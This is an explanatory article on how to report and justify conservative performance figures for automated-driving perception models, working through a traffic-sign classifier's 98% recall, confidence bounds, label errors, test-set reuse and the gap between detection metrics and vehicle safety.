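# Reporting a conservative performance value for a perception model, and how to justify it

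## What does it mean to report a conservative value for a perception model?

A perception model is software, now usually a trained neural network, that turns the output of a sensor such as a camera into a description of the objects in view, including pedestrians and stop signs. An automated vehicle uses that description to plan, brake and steer. Developers tend to summarise a model's performance with a single figure from a test, for instance "98% recall". Reporting a conservative value means replacing that figure with a lower one that allows for the ways the test may overstate the model's performance. This matters most when the figure is used as evidence that a vehicle is safe.

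### How developers test a perception model

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic sign detector that works in two stages. The first stage draws a box around each object in a video frame. The second stage, a classifier, labels the contents of each box, for example as "stop sign". One frame from an ordinary HD camera holds over six million numbers, and nobody can write down by hand which patterns of numbers amount to a stop sign. Developers therefore collect example images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model's performance on images outside the training set matters most, so the developers hold back a second set of labelled images, the test set, and compare the finished model's outputs on those images with the labels.

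Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, did this with a classifier for German traffic signs. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on a benchmark that sorts sign images into 43 classes, and imagined using it in a highway pilot, a function that drives the car on motorways. They were particularly interested in construction signs. When one appears, the pilot should switch off and hand control back to the driver, so a missed sign could leave the car driving itself into roadworks. The training set contained 1,500 images of construction signs, and the test set contained 480.

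With only this class in view, every test image falls into one of four groups.

| | Classifier reports a construction sign | Classifier reports another sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Image shows a construction sign** | 470 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Image shows another sign** | 10 false positives (FP) | 12,149 true negatives (TN) |

These counts add up to 12,639, ten more than the 12,629 test images that Herd and Burton mention elsewhere in the paper, but the difference is too small to affect any percentage below. Three common metrics follow from the table:

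- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 12,619 / 12,639 = 99.8%.
- Precision is the share of reported construction signs that really are construction signs: TP / (TP + FP) = 470 / 480 = 97.9%.
- Recall is the share of real construction signs that the classifier recognises: TP / (TP + FN) = 470 / 480 = 97.9%, or 98% in round figures.

Precision and recall coincide here only because the classifier happened to make ten errors of each kind. (Herd and Burton print 97% for precision. They also report an accuracy of 98%, but that covers all 43 classes together and is not comparable with the 99.8% above.)

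The accuracy figure is very high because about 96% of the test images show some other sign, and the classifier gets credit for each one that it does not mistake for a construction sign. A program that answered "another sign" to every image would miss all 480 construction signs and still reach an accuracy of 96.2%. One that missed half of them, with the same ten false positives, would reach 98.0%. Recall counts only how many of the 480 construction signs the classifier recognises, which is why Herd and Burton chose it as their main safety metric. Metrics are not always chosen this deliberately. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, examined 138 competitions in biomedical image analysis and found that in 24% of them the organisers had based the choice of metrics on common practice in the field.

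### Where the model has to work, and how well

A sign classifier only has to work within the operational design domain (ODD) of its automated driving system, which is the set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions for which the makers designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines the term in much this way and mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day. An ODD can be a list. The example in Herd and Burton's paper has seven entries (time of day, fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections and shadows), each with two to five possible values, which gives 960 combinations, though some of them could hardly occur. Each combination, such as fog on a wet road in the evening, is called a situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*,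 divide the ODD into situations because a camera-based system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single failure rate for the whole domain can hide the difference.

How well the model has to work depends on the vehicle around it. A safety requirement on a component states what that component must achieve for the whole system to be acceptably safe. Paterson and colleagues derive one for stop signs. They divide the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, by the number of stop signs a vehicle would meet over that distance. This gives the permissible chance of missing any single sign. The camera films each sign many times as the vehicle approaches, so the detector can miss it in some frames, provided it detects the sign early enough for the vehicle to brake comfortably. In their worked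 example, the detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. This is different from having to detect 95% of signs. The detector must also report nonexistent stop signs in fewer than 1% of frames. Herd and Burton set no numerical requirement for their construction signs, though they call 98% a good value, "but certainly not sufficient".

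A safety case connects the requirement to the test result. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. A measured recall is one item of that evidence. It supports a limited claim about one component, and the argument must then show how that claim bears on the safety of the vehicle. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, observed that industry had not agreed on which methods suffice to evaluate a machine-learning function in a safety-critical role, so the evidence is open to challenge. Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them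 as built around a safety-case approach. A draft UN regulation on the approval of such vehicles is still in its objection period. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

### Measured value, true performance and bound

The 98% is a measured value, calculated from 470 correct results on 480 images. It is exact for those images, but a safety case needs the classifier's true performance, which is its recall across all the construction signs that vehicles will meet on the road within the ODD. Nobody can observe that before the vehicles have driven.

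The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let i stand for any view of a construction sign that a vehicle could meet within the ODD, let p(i) be the probability of meeting it, and let c(i) be 1 if the classifier recognises the sign in that view and 0 if it does not. Then

measured recall = (sum of c over the 480 test images) / 480

true recall = (sum of p(i) × c(i) over all possible views) / (sum of p(i) over all possible views)

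The first line weights every test image equally, while the second weights each view by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of construction signs in clear weather and 80% in snow. If 1% of the test images show snow, its measured recall will be about 98.8%. If 10% of the signs on the road are seen in snow, its true recall is 97.1%, and it misses more than twice as many signs as the test suggested, even though the test results were counted correctly.

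Herd and Burton relate the two quantities with an "approximately equal" sign, which they see as the problem because the safety engineer does not know how far apart the two sides are. Their version of the second line is also more demanding than the one above. It counts inputs for which the model's output meets a safety guarantee, such as avoiding hazardous actions, rather than inputs the model labels correctly. Testing on labelled images cannot directly check whether the output meets that guarantee, so recall serves as a proxy.

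The same distinction appears in the testing of language models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the performance on the questions in a given test, from "generalized accuracy", the performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margins of error are larger for generalized accuracy because the test contains only a selection of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. The same reasoning applies to images of signs.

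The true performance cannot be known, so an engineer can report either the measured value or a lower bound. The measured value is a best guess, and the true performance may be higher or lower. A lower bound is a value that the true performance does not fall below, at a stated confidence level and under stated assumptions. Herd and Burton calculated a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% from the counts of 470 and 10 alone. The lower end, 95.6%, is a bound, and reporting it instead of the measured 98% makes a weaker claim that is harder to prove wrong. A reader needs the confidence level and the assumptions to interpret the 95.6%.

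### Which way is cautious?

A conservative value errs towards lower performance, so that if it is wrong, the model is better than reported. This means reporting a smaller number for recall, precision or accuracy, and a larger one for an error rate. The same change can give quite different impressions depending on which kind of metric is used. A drop in recall from 98% to 94% sounds slighter than a rise in missed signs from about two in a hundred to six.

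Which metric needs a conservative value depends on the hazard. For the highway pilot, the dangerous error is a missed construction sign, so the conservative value is a low recall. For stop signs, false detections matter too. Paterson and colleagues point out that a vehicle braking for a nonexistent stop sign risks being hit from behind and may provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. The European Commission's definition of operational safety likewise covers both false and missed detections. Addressing needless braking requires a conservative value for false detections, which a conservative recall does not provide. Setting a detector to report signs on weaker evidence will usually catch more real signs but also raise more false alarms, and Paterson and colleagues note that safety requirements often have to balance metrics for this kind of reason.

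Lowering a reported figure does not by itself make it conservative. If the classifier's true recall were 90%, reporting 94% instead of 98% would still be optimistic. Some researchers call a result conservative only if it comes with a proof. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) calls an analysis of a whole system conservative if the true probability that the system stays safe lies between the minimum and maximum that the analysis returns. The paper derives this property from confidence intervals for the perception component and from explicit assumptions.

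### The proposal to replace 98% with 94%

Herd and Burton argued that, from a safety perspective, the recall of their sign classifier should go down as "at most 94%". They had three doubts about the measured 98%. The sample of 480 images is fairly small. The confidence that the model attaches to its own answers may not match how often it is right, a property that goes by the name of calibration. And the test images may not cover the ODD. To combine these doubts they used Subjective Logic, a calculus that sets aside an explicit share of uncertainty next to belief and disbelief, so that each doubt widens the interval around the measured value. Sample size took the lower end to 95.6% and calibration took it to 94%. Gaps in the test data could only push it further down, hence "at most". (A plain-language account from the institute where both worked, Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of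 AI safety*, gives the figure after calibration as approximately 95%.)

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) later took a similar step. It starts from a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. With so many cones, the counts alone leave very little uncertainty, and the paper adds more uncertainty to reflect doubts such as not knowing enough about the quality of the dataset.

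A few percentage points can decide whether a component passes. If it must recognise 95% of construction signs, a reported value of 98% would pass comfortably, 95.6% would narrowly pass and 94% would fail. Someone would then have to improve the model, restrict the ODD or find a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle because of this calculation. Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and write that further empirical analysis must establish how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. The following sections examine whether reductions such as the one from 98% to 94% can be justified.

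## Why is a headline accuracy, precision or recall figure weak evidence of safety?

A test measures how often a model labels images correctly, while a safety case is about how often the vehicles that use the model stay out of danger. Testing on a million construction signs instead of 480 would not remove this difference.

### Two ratios

Herd and Burton's version of measured and true performance is a pair of ratios built on a contract: whenever an input satisfies the assumptions A about the operating conditions, the output of the model M must satisfy a safety guarantee G. No perception model keeps such a contract every time, so the aim is to keep it often enough, and a test can only approximate how often that is:

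(number of test samples j where A(j) and P(j, M(j)) hold) / (number of test samples j where A(j) holds)

≈ (sum of p(i) over inputs i where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold) / (sum of p(i) over inputs i where A(i) holds)

As before, p(i) is the probability of meeting input i. P is a property that testers can check, here whether the classifier named the sign correctly, so the first ratio is the familiar 470/480. (Herd and Burton call both ratios failure rates, but as printed they count successes.)

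Accuracy, precision and recall weight inputs differently, just as measured and true recall do, and an average can hide situations in which the model performs very poorly. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added artificial snow to images from the same German benchmark, and the share of missed stop signs rose from 3.33% to 32.6%.

The ratios also measure P, which is different from G. If the classifier misreads a construction sign in one frame but reads it correctly in the next, P fails once, but the highway pilot still hands over in good time, so G holds. G can also fail while P holds, for example when the classifier names every sign correctly but the detection stage before it draws the box too late for the driver to take over. The measured value can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and we can't tell which from the value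 alone.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the unknown difference between the two ratios an "assurance gap", and predicts that closing it will take qualitative arguments as well as statistics. The formulation goes back to *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, which says such an argument must show that if the measurement exceeds its target, the probability of meeting the guarantee also exceeds the required level. This requires a demonstrable correlation between the two, which a reported recall of 98% does not establish.

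### Errors that can lead to a hazard

Recall counts every miss equally. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers it by the same amount as missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course, an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026).

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, proposed "risk-aware" metrics that count only the errors that can contribute to a hazard. They start from a driving scenario in which a wrong move by the vehicle would cause a crash, and work out which sequences of perception errors would produce that move. They then break the sequences down into types of error that a tester can recognise in a single frame. Finally they list conditions that affect perception without changing the driving task, such as crowded scenes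 or rain. For scenario i, condition j and error type k, the metric is

m(i, j, k) = (test frames from scenario i under condition j in which the model makes error k) / (all test frames from scenario i under condition j)

(The printed definition has "not in" where the explanation around it requires "in", so taken literally it would count the harmless frames.)

Their worked case is a stopped car ahead. The model is PointPillars, a detector that works on point clouds from a lidar, a laser scanner. Only a failure to detect the vehicle directly in front counts as an error, so a missed cyclist on the pavement does not affect the result. They used 1,479 ordinary frames and 67 crowded ones with a car ahead, all from KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe. The detector missed that car in 5.2% of the ordinary frames and 4.5% of the crowded ones.

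Unlike a general recall figure, these percentages can be traced to a particular way of crashing. This approach requires a hazard analysis for every scenario, but Salay and colleagues carried out only one, so the risk from all the other scenarios is an unspecified term in their sum.

Most of the errors a detector makes have little bearing on safety. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection systems on two large driving datasets and calculated how hard the vehicle would have had to brake, or how much speed it would have lost, because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they had set for a critical event. The remaining errors look worse than they are, because the check for possible collisions ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. This does not make the detectors safe, but it means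 that the total error count can rise or fall without much change in the few errors that matter.

### The same recall with fewer collisions

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) simulated an aircraft with a camera that looks for other aircraft. When the detector reports one, a controller can order a climb or a descent. A missed detection matters most when there is just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft, and makes no difference once it is too late to avoid a collision.

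The researchers calculated this risk for each combination of relative altitude and time to conflict, and used it to change the training in two ways. They added a penalty for risky misses to the quantity that training minimises, and they generated more training images from the situations where a miss is most dangerous. They compared four designs (neither change, each alone, and both together), trained each three times on 10,000 images, and flew each through 1,000 simulated encounters. Without avoiding action, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally.

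| Design | Recall | Precision | Near mid-air collisions against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.38 | 0.78 | – |
| Risk penalty | 0.37 | 0.82 | slightly fewer |
| Risk-driven images | 0.39 | 0.77 | 33% fewer |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.79 | 37% fewer |

The differences in recall are within the spread between training runs, so anyone choosing among the four models by recall would have had no reason to prefer the last. Someone choosing by precision would have picked the second. Corso and colleagues measured recall on images with intruders spread evenly over the camera's field of view, so a detection at a harmless moment counted as much as one that prevented a collision. The encounters were simple, with both aircraft flying straight until one took avoiding action, so the 37% may not carry over to real airspace. The experiment still shows that collision risk can change a good deal with little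 change in recall.

### One frame and one encounter

A recall of 0.38 would be far too low if the aircraft's camera took only one picture of the intruder, but it takes many during an encounter. A car's camera also takes many pictures of each road sign. Paterson and colleagues require a detector to find the stop sign in 95% of frames, but they don't specify how the missed frames are distributed across signs.

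Suppose a detector has ten frames to find a stop sign before the vehicle must start braking, and the hazard is missing the sign in all ten. Each row below describes a detector with 95% recall per frame.

| How the misses are distributed | Signs missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is an independent 5% chance of a miss | 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion |
| The detector never finds 1% of signs, and misses the others independently in about 4% of frames | 1 in 100 |
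| The detector never finds 5% of signs, and always finds the others | 1 in 20 |

The result in the first row is unrealistically good because successive frames show nearly the same picture. Whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as a sticker or an overhanging branch, usually still hides it in the next. In the second row, only one sign in a hundred is permanently invisible, but those signs account for almost all of the risk.

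Salay and colleagues made this calculation for a vehicle that approaches the stopped car at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the car ahead only after nine consecutive misses. A crash becomes unavoidable only if braking then lapses for another five frames at the worst possible moment. A hazard therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and occur in 5.2% of frames, the binomial formula puts the chance of 14 or more at about six in ten million. (Salay and colleagues first raise the 5.2% to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, and get about 12 in a million.) If instead the detector misses 5.2% of cars for the whole approach, the chance is 5.2%, more than 80,000 times higher. Salay and colleagues admit that independence is a fair assumption only for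 typical cars. If a car is unusual, a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the rest.

Misses persist in practice. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a detector failed to match a vehicle in its own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames. The detector found 56% of cars on that dataset, so if its misses were independent, it would almost never miss the same car 160 times in a row. In this case, moderate braking would have been enough.

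False detections can persist as well. Another system reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and the unnecessary braking would have slowed the vehicle by a total of 26 km/h. A tracker can filter out a false detection that lasts a single frame, so the proportion of bad frames again matters less than how they cluster.

### What a composite score conceals

Many reports merge precision and recall into one number. One such number is the F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A classifier with 99% precision and 90% recall scores 94.3%, and so does one with 90% precision and 99% recall. Given 480 construction signs, the first misses 48 and the second about five. The F1 score doesn't show this difference, which is the one that matters for the highway pilot.

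Testers usually score object detectors by mean average precision. They vary the confidence threshold for reporting an object, average the precision over the resulting levels of recall, and then average the results over all object classes. The second average can hide complete failure on one class. On a benchmark with 43 kinds of sign, a detector that never found a construction sign would lose at most 1/43 of the maximum score, or 2.3 percentage points.

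Separating the errors and weighing their consequences gives very different results. These are Kaul and colleagues' figures for cars on nuScenes, one of their two datasets. An error that persists on the same object counts only once.

| System | Missed cars | Peak braking demand from misses, summed (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Speed lost to phantoms, summed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
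| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint reports more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they slow the vehicle by a third less. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, removes most phantoms but misses the most cars. Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends on the vehicle and its other sensors. The table does not show which system is best, because all three ran at the same confidence threshold, which is stricter for some than for others.

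Even separate counts of misses and false alarms don't show why an error happened. Burton and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector and examined the signals inside the network. Some signals were active for over 80% of pedestrians whose lower body was visible, but for at most 25% once the researchers masked the lower half. A network that relies on legs may miss a person standing behind a pushchair. The number of missed pedestrians would not reveal that weakness, particularly if few people in the test images are partly hidden.

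### Do standard metrics predict how a vehicle drives?

Researchers can test the link between metric and outcome directly by putting different models into the same vehicle and comparing how it drives with each. This is expensive, and most of the evidence comes from simulators.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, scored a detector by how much its errors change the path a planning program chooses. In scenes where their metric disagreed with the standard ones, people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. This result measures human judgement, not collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. They found that average precision predicted driving performance less well than the nuScenes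 Detection Score, which also accounts for errors in an object's position, size, orientation and speed. They also warned against relying only on planner-centric metrics.

A more recent comparison tests the programs that plan the vehicle's path, so it applies to detectors only by analogy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares planners' scores on recorded drives with their scores in a simulator, where the vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. A common metric on recordings is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. Its rank correlation with the simulator's driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with better driving. The p-value was 0.43, so the data are compatible with no relation, though a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate one. A metric that briefly simulates the planned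 path and checks it for safety and progress predicted the simulator's score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

The choice of metric therefore matters a lot, and metrics closer to the driving task tend to correlate better with driving performance. But even a correlation of 0.90 only makes it likely that the higher-scoring of two planners drives better. It doesn't show whether either drives safely enough.

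### Wrong labels and repeated tests

All of this assumes that the counts, 470 and 10, are correct, but they depend on labels, and people who label images overlook things. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used datasets and had at least 11 people judge the class of each object. Experts also searched 500 or 600 images from each dataset for visible objects that the original labels left out. They found that 11.1% of objects had no label in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers deliberately excluded from scoring.

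Many of these objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, missing labels amounted to 2.4% to 7.3% of the original number of labels. Wrong classes were rarer, at 0.1% to 1.2%.

Missing labels lower measured precision and can raise measured recall, because a detector that finds an unlabelled car is marked as raising a false alarm, while a miss isn't counted. Suppose that 13 of 100 visible cars have no label, and that a detector finds 95% of the labelled cars but only half of the others, which are harder to see. Its measured recall is 95%, but its recall over all visible cars is 89%. How much this matters for safety depends on whether the unlabelled cars are far away or about to pull out.

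When a model makes few errors, a few wrong labels can change the error count substantially. Here, five wrong labels, about 1% of 480, could halve the number of misses or raise it by half. If five of the classifier's ten apparent misses were really other signs with the wrong label, it missed only five construction signs. If instead all ten misses were real, and the classifier also missed five construction signs that were labelled as something else, it missed 15.

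Reusing a test set also adds an optimistic bias. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the sign classifier, each with a true recall of 97%, and keeps the one that does best on the 480 signs. On average, a version would miss about 14. If the versions err independently, the best of them will typically miss about eight, and the team will report 98.3% for a classifier that is no better than the rest. In practice, the versions would tend to fail on the same difficult images, which reduces the bias. But the bias can grow if developers study the failures and adjust the training to fix them, because they are then in effect training on the test set. Using a fresh test set that nobody has used to make decisions removes the bias. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* includes the independence of training and test data among the claims that a safety argument must support.

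### What the figures are good for

The standard metrics are still useful. They are easy to compute and repeatable, and many of their defects matter less in a comparison. Two models tested on the same images face the same wrong labels and the same missing situations, so a difference between their scores can be informative even if both scores are inaccurate. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely intact. But rankings can also change. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected labels in a test of whether models that answer questions about images report objects that are not there. Errors were more common among the "yes" labels, and correcting the labels changed the F1 ranking heavily. Still, if a retrained sign classifier misses 25 of the 480 signs instead of ten, its developers have good reason to look for a fault first.

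The figures are also more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. Burton and colleagues note that errors on a test set directly reveal the model's weaknesses on realistic inputs. If the highway pilot needed a classifier that recognises 99.5% of construction signs, a classifier that just met this requirement would miss ten or more out of 480 only about once in 5,000 such tests. The measured 98%, or about ten misses, would therefore be enough to reject the classifier, provided that the labels are right and the test images are no harder than those on the road. Even a perfect score would leave the doubts about exposure, persistent misses and the vehicle's response.

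## How far does sample size alone lower the estimate?

Suppose that every label is right and that the 480 test images are an independent random sample of the construction signs vehicles will meet. Most doubts about the measured 98% recall then disappear, but another 480 images drawn the same way would probably have produced a different number of misses. Allowing for this variation with standard statistics lowers the estimate by a fairly small amount, from 98% to about 96.5%. However, the images in the German sign benchmark are not independent, and allowing for that can lower the estimate much further.

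### The exact lower bound

Let p be the true recall. If each of n images is an independent trial with the same chance p of success, the probability that the classifier recognises exactly k of them follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A classifier with a true recall of 98% would miss 9.6 of 480 images on average, and usually between 4 and 16. The recall measured in one test would therefore usually be between about 96.7% and 99.2%.

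A lower bound reverses this reasoning. The classifier missed ten images, so which values of p make a result at least that good plausible?

| True recall | Chance of ten misses or fewer in 480 images |
|---|---|
| 98% | 63% |
| 97% | 15% |
| 96.5% | 5% |
| 96% | 1.5% |

A classifier with 96% recall would need unusual luck to do this well. The exact lower bound, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, is the recall L at which the chance of such a good result falls to a chosen small number δ:

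(sum over k from 470 to 480 of C(480, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(480 − k)) = δ

The confidence level is 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, L is 96.5%. L is also the δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters TP and FN + 1, here Beta(470, 11), so you can compute it with most statistical software instead of solving the equation by hand.

The 95% means that bounds calculated this way will be at or below the true recall in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true recall is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because they provide this guarantee. The 95% is not the probability that this particular classifier has a recall above 96.5%, because in this framework the true recall is a fixed unknown number and only the test result is random.

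The bound also applies to average performance. In the same paper, the researchers simulated a car braking for an obstacle, using a detector whose success depended on distance. They divided the distances into bins and calculated an exact interval for each. The resulting range for the car's safety contained the correct value only when the bins were very narrow, because in a wide bin the detector could perform much worse at one end than at the other. They had to widen the intervals further to allow for this variation within bins.

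Narrow bins lower the bound because each contains less data. Making several claims at once lowers it further because each claim needs more confidence. If ten bounds must all hold together with 95% confidence, the paper's method allows each one a tenth of the 5% error, so each needs 99.5% confidence. Suppose someone splits the 480 signs into ten situations with 48 images and one miss in each. The measured recall is still 97.9% in every situation, but the lower bound for each is only 85.5%.

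### The Bayesian bound

Herd and Burton take the Bayesian route, in which the true recall has a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor knows. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every recall between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the test. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after the test is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed result. The prior is constant, so this leaves

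density of p ∝ p^TP × (1 − p)^FN

which is the distribution Beta(TP + 1, FN + 1), here Beta(471, 11). Its mean is 471/482 = 97.7%, as if the test had included one more success and one more miss. Its 5% quantile, the Bayesian lower bound, is 96.5%. The exact method uses Beta(470, 11), which differs by a single success, so the two bounds agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

This bound does support the statement that the true recall exceeds 96.5% with 95% probability. The same distribution gives only a 37% probability that it exceeds 98%. Both probabilities depend on the prior as well as the data. A uniform prior gives only a 5% probability to a recall above 95%. That may seem too low for a modern sign classifier, but a team whose previous five versions all had 90% recall on the road would have reason to set that probability lower. With 480 independent images, the choice among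 reasonably flat priors hardly matters. It matters more when the test is small or the requirement is so strict that the test can barely demonstrate it.

### One tail or two

A central 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower end is a 97.5% confidence bound, which is lower than the one-sided 95% bound. Only the lower end matters for a safety argument about missed signs, so a one-sided bound is the natural choice, provided the team chose it before seeing the results and states it in the report.

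For 470 out of 480, the different methods give:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 96.5% | – |
| Beta(471, 11), one-sided 95% | 96.5% | – |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Beta(471, 11), central 95% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Beta(471, 11), central 99% | 95.6% | 99.1% |

Herd and Burton report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%, but these are the ends of the central 99% interval, so the label appears to be wrong. Their 95.6% is still a valid lower bound, but at 99.5% confidence, so the drop from 98% to 95.6% overstates how much sample size lowers the estimate at the stated 95% level. Fraunhofer IKS gives 96% for the same step, which is consistent with the 96.2% in the table.

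Against a requirement of 96%, the classifier would pass at 95% or 97.5% confidence and fail at 99.5%, although all three calculations are correct.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Many engineers use a simpler formula, which treats the measured recall r as normally distributed around the true one:

lower bound ≈ r − z × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645. With a recall of 470 out of 480, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of 96.8%, while the exact bound is 96.5%. The approximation is only 0.3 percentage points too high here, but the error grows as recall approaches 100%.

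If a test has no misses, 1 − r is zero and the formula puts the lower bound at 100%, even for a test of three images. The exact bound for 480 out of 480 is 99.4%. *From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin* (2025), a paper on learned collision detection, states the equivalent formula for an upper bound, which gives zero for an event that never occurs in the sample.

When there are only a few misses, the formula gives a plausible number that is wrong more often than it should be. A classifier with a true recall of 99% will miss two or fewer of 480 independent images about 14% of the time, and the approximate "95%" lower bound will then be above 99%. The exact bound is above 99% only 4.7% of the time. The approximation is wrong more often because the binomial distribution is lopsided near 100%, and a lucky test lowers both the number of misses and the formula's estimate of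 the uncertainty in that number.

A common rule of thumb allows the approximation once the sample is larger than 30, and Salay and colleagues include this rule in their safety-case template. One of their two samples shows why the rule is unreliable. The detector missed the car ahead in three of their 67 crowded frames. At the 99% level (two-sided), the approximation gives an upper limit of 11.0% for the miss rate, while the exact limit is 15.4%. The approximation needs enough misses to be accurate, and three is too few however many frames there are. The exact limit is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the approximation in a safety case.

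### Tests without a miss

When the classifier recognises every sign, the exact bound reduces to one line. The probability that a classifier with recall p gets n independent signs right is p^n. To support a recall of p with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be no larger than δ, so

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(p)

For 99% recall at 95% confidence, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 signs. At the same confidence, 99.9% recall takes 2,995 signs and 99.99% takes 29,956, so each additional nine multiplies the sample size by about ten. At 95% confidence, the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable miss rate. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the sample size much less, from 299 signs to 459 for 99% recall.

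If the model misses even one sign, the test must include more signs to support the same claim. This table shows the total number of signs needed at 95% confidence.

| Misses in the test | Signs needed for 99% recall | Signs needed for 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 |

With ten misses, a team needs 1,693 signs, a measured recall of 99.4%, to claim 99%. The confidence level assumes that the team fixed the size of the test in advance. If the team instead keeps adding signs until the result supports the claim, it is more likely to pass by luck.

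A good classifier can also fail a test that is too short. A classifier with a true recall of 99.95% has only a 22% chance of getting all 2,995 signs right, even though its recall is above the 99.9% target. Planning a test therefore also involves calculating the probability that a classifier that meets the target will pass.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) made this calculation in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* for a simplified car that drives along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. They wanted to show that the perception system fails to place an object within braking distance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. They assumed a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, used exact one-sided bounds, and required an 80% chance that the demonstration would succeed.

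| Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 92% | 15,922 |
| 95% | 19,439 |
| 98% | 26,493 |
| 99% | 31,839 |
| 99.5% | 35,939 |

At 95% confidence, the larger test needs about six and a half times as many cases as a test that allows no failures. It allows up to 12 failures, and a system that fails once in 2,000 cases would produce about ten.

Their argument also needs a limit on how often objects lie in the road, because the number of collisions depends on this as well as on perception. In their example, the target is fewer than one collision in 100,000 km, which is met if there is less than one object per 100 km and the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The two claims' chances of being wrong add up, so 95% confidence in each gives at least 90% confidence in the conclusion. For a stricter target of one collision in a million kilometres, they calculated that 15,922 perception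 samples and about 26,500 km of road observations would support 90% overall confidence, if objects were also half as common as the limit allowed. They considered this amount of data manageable in practice.

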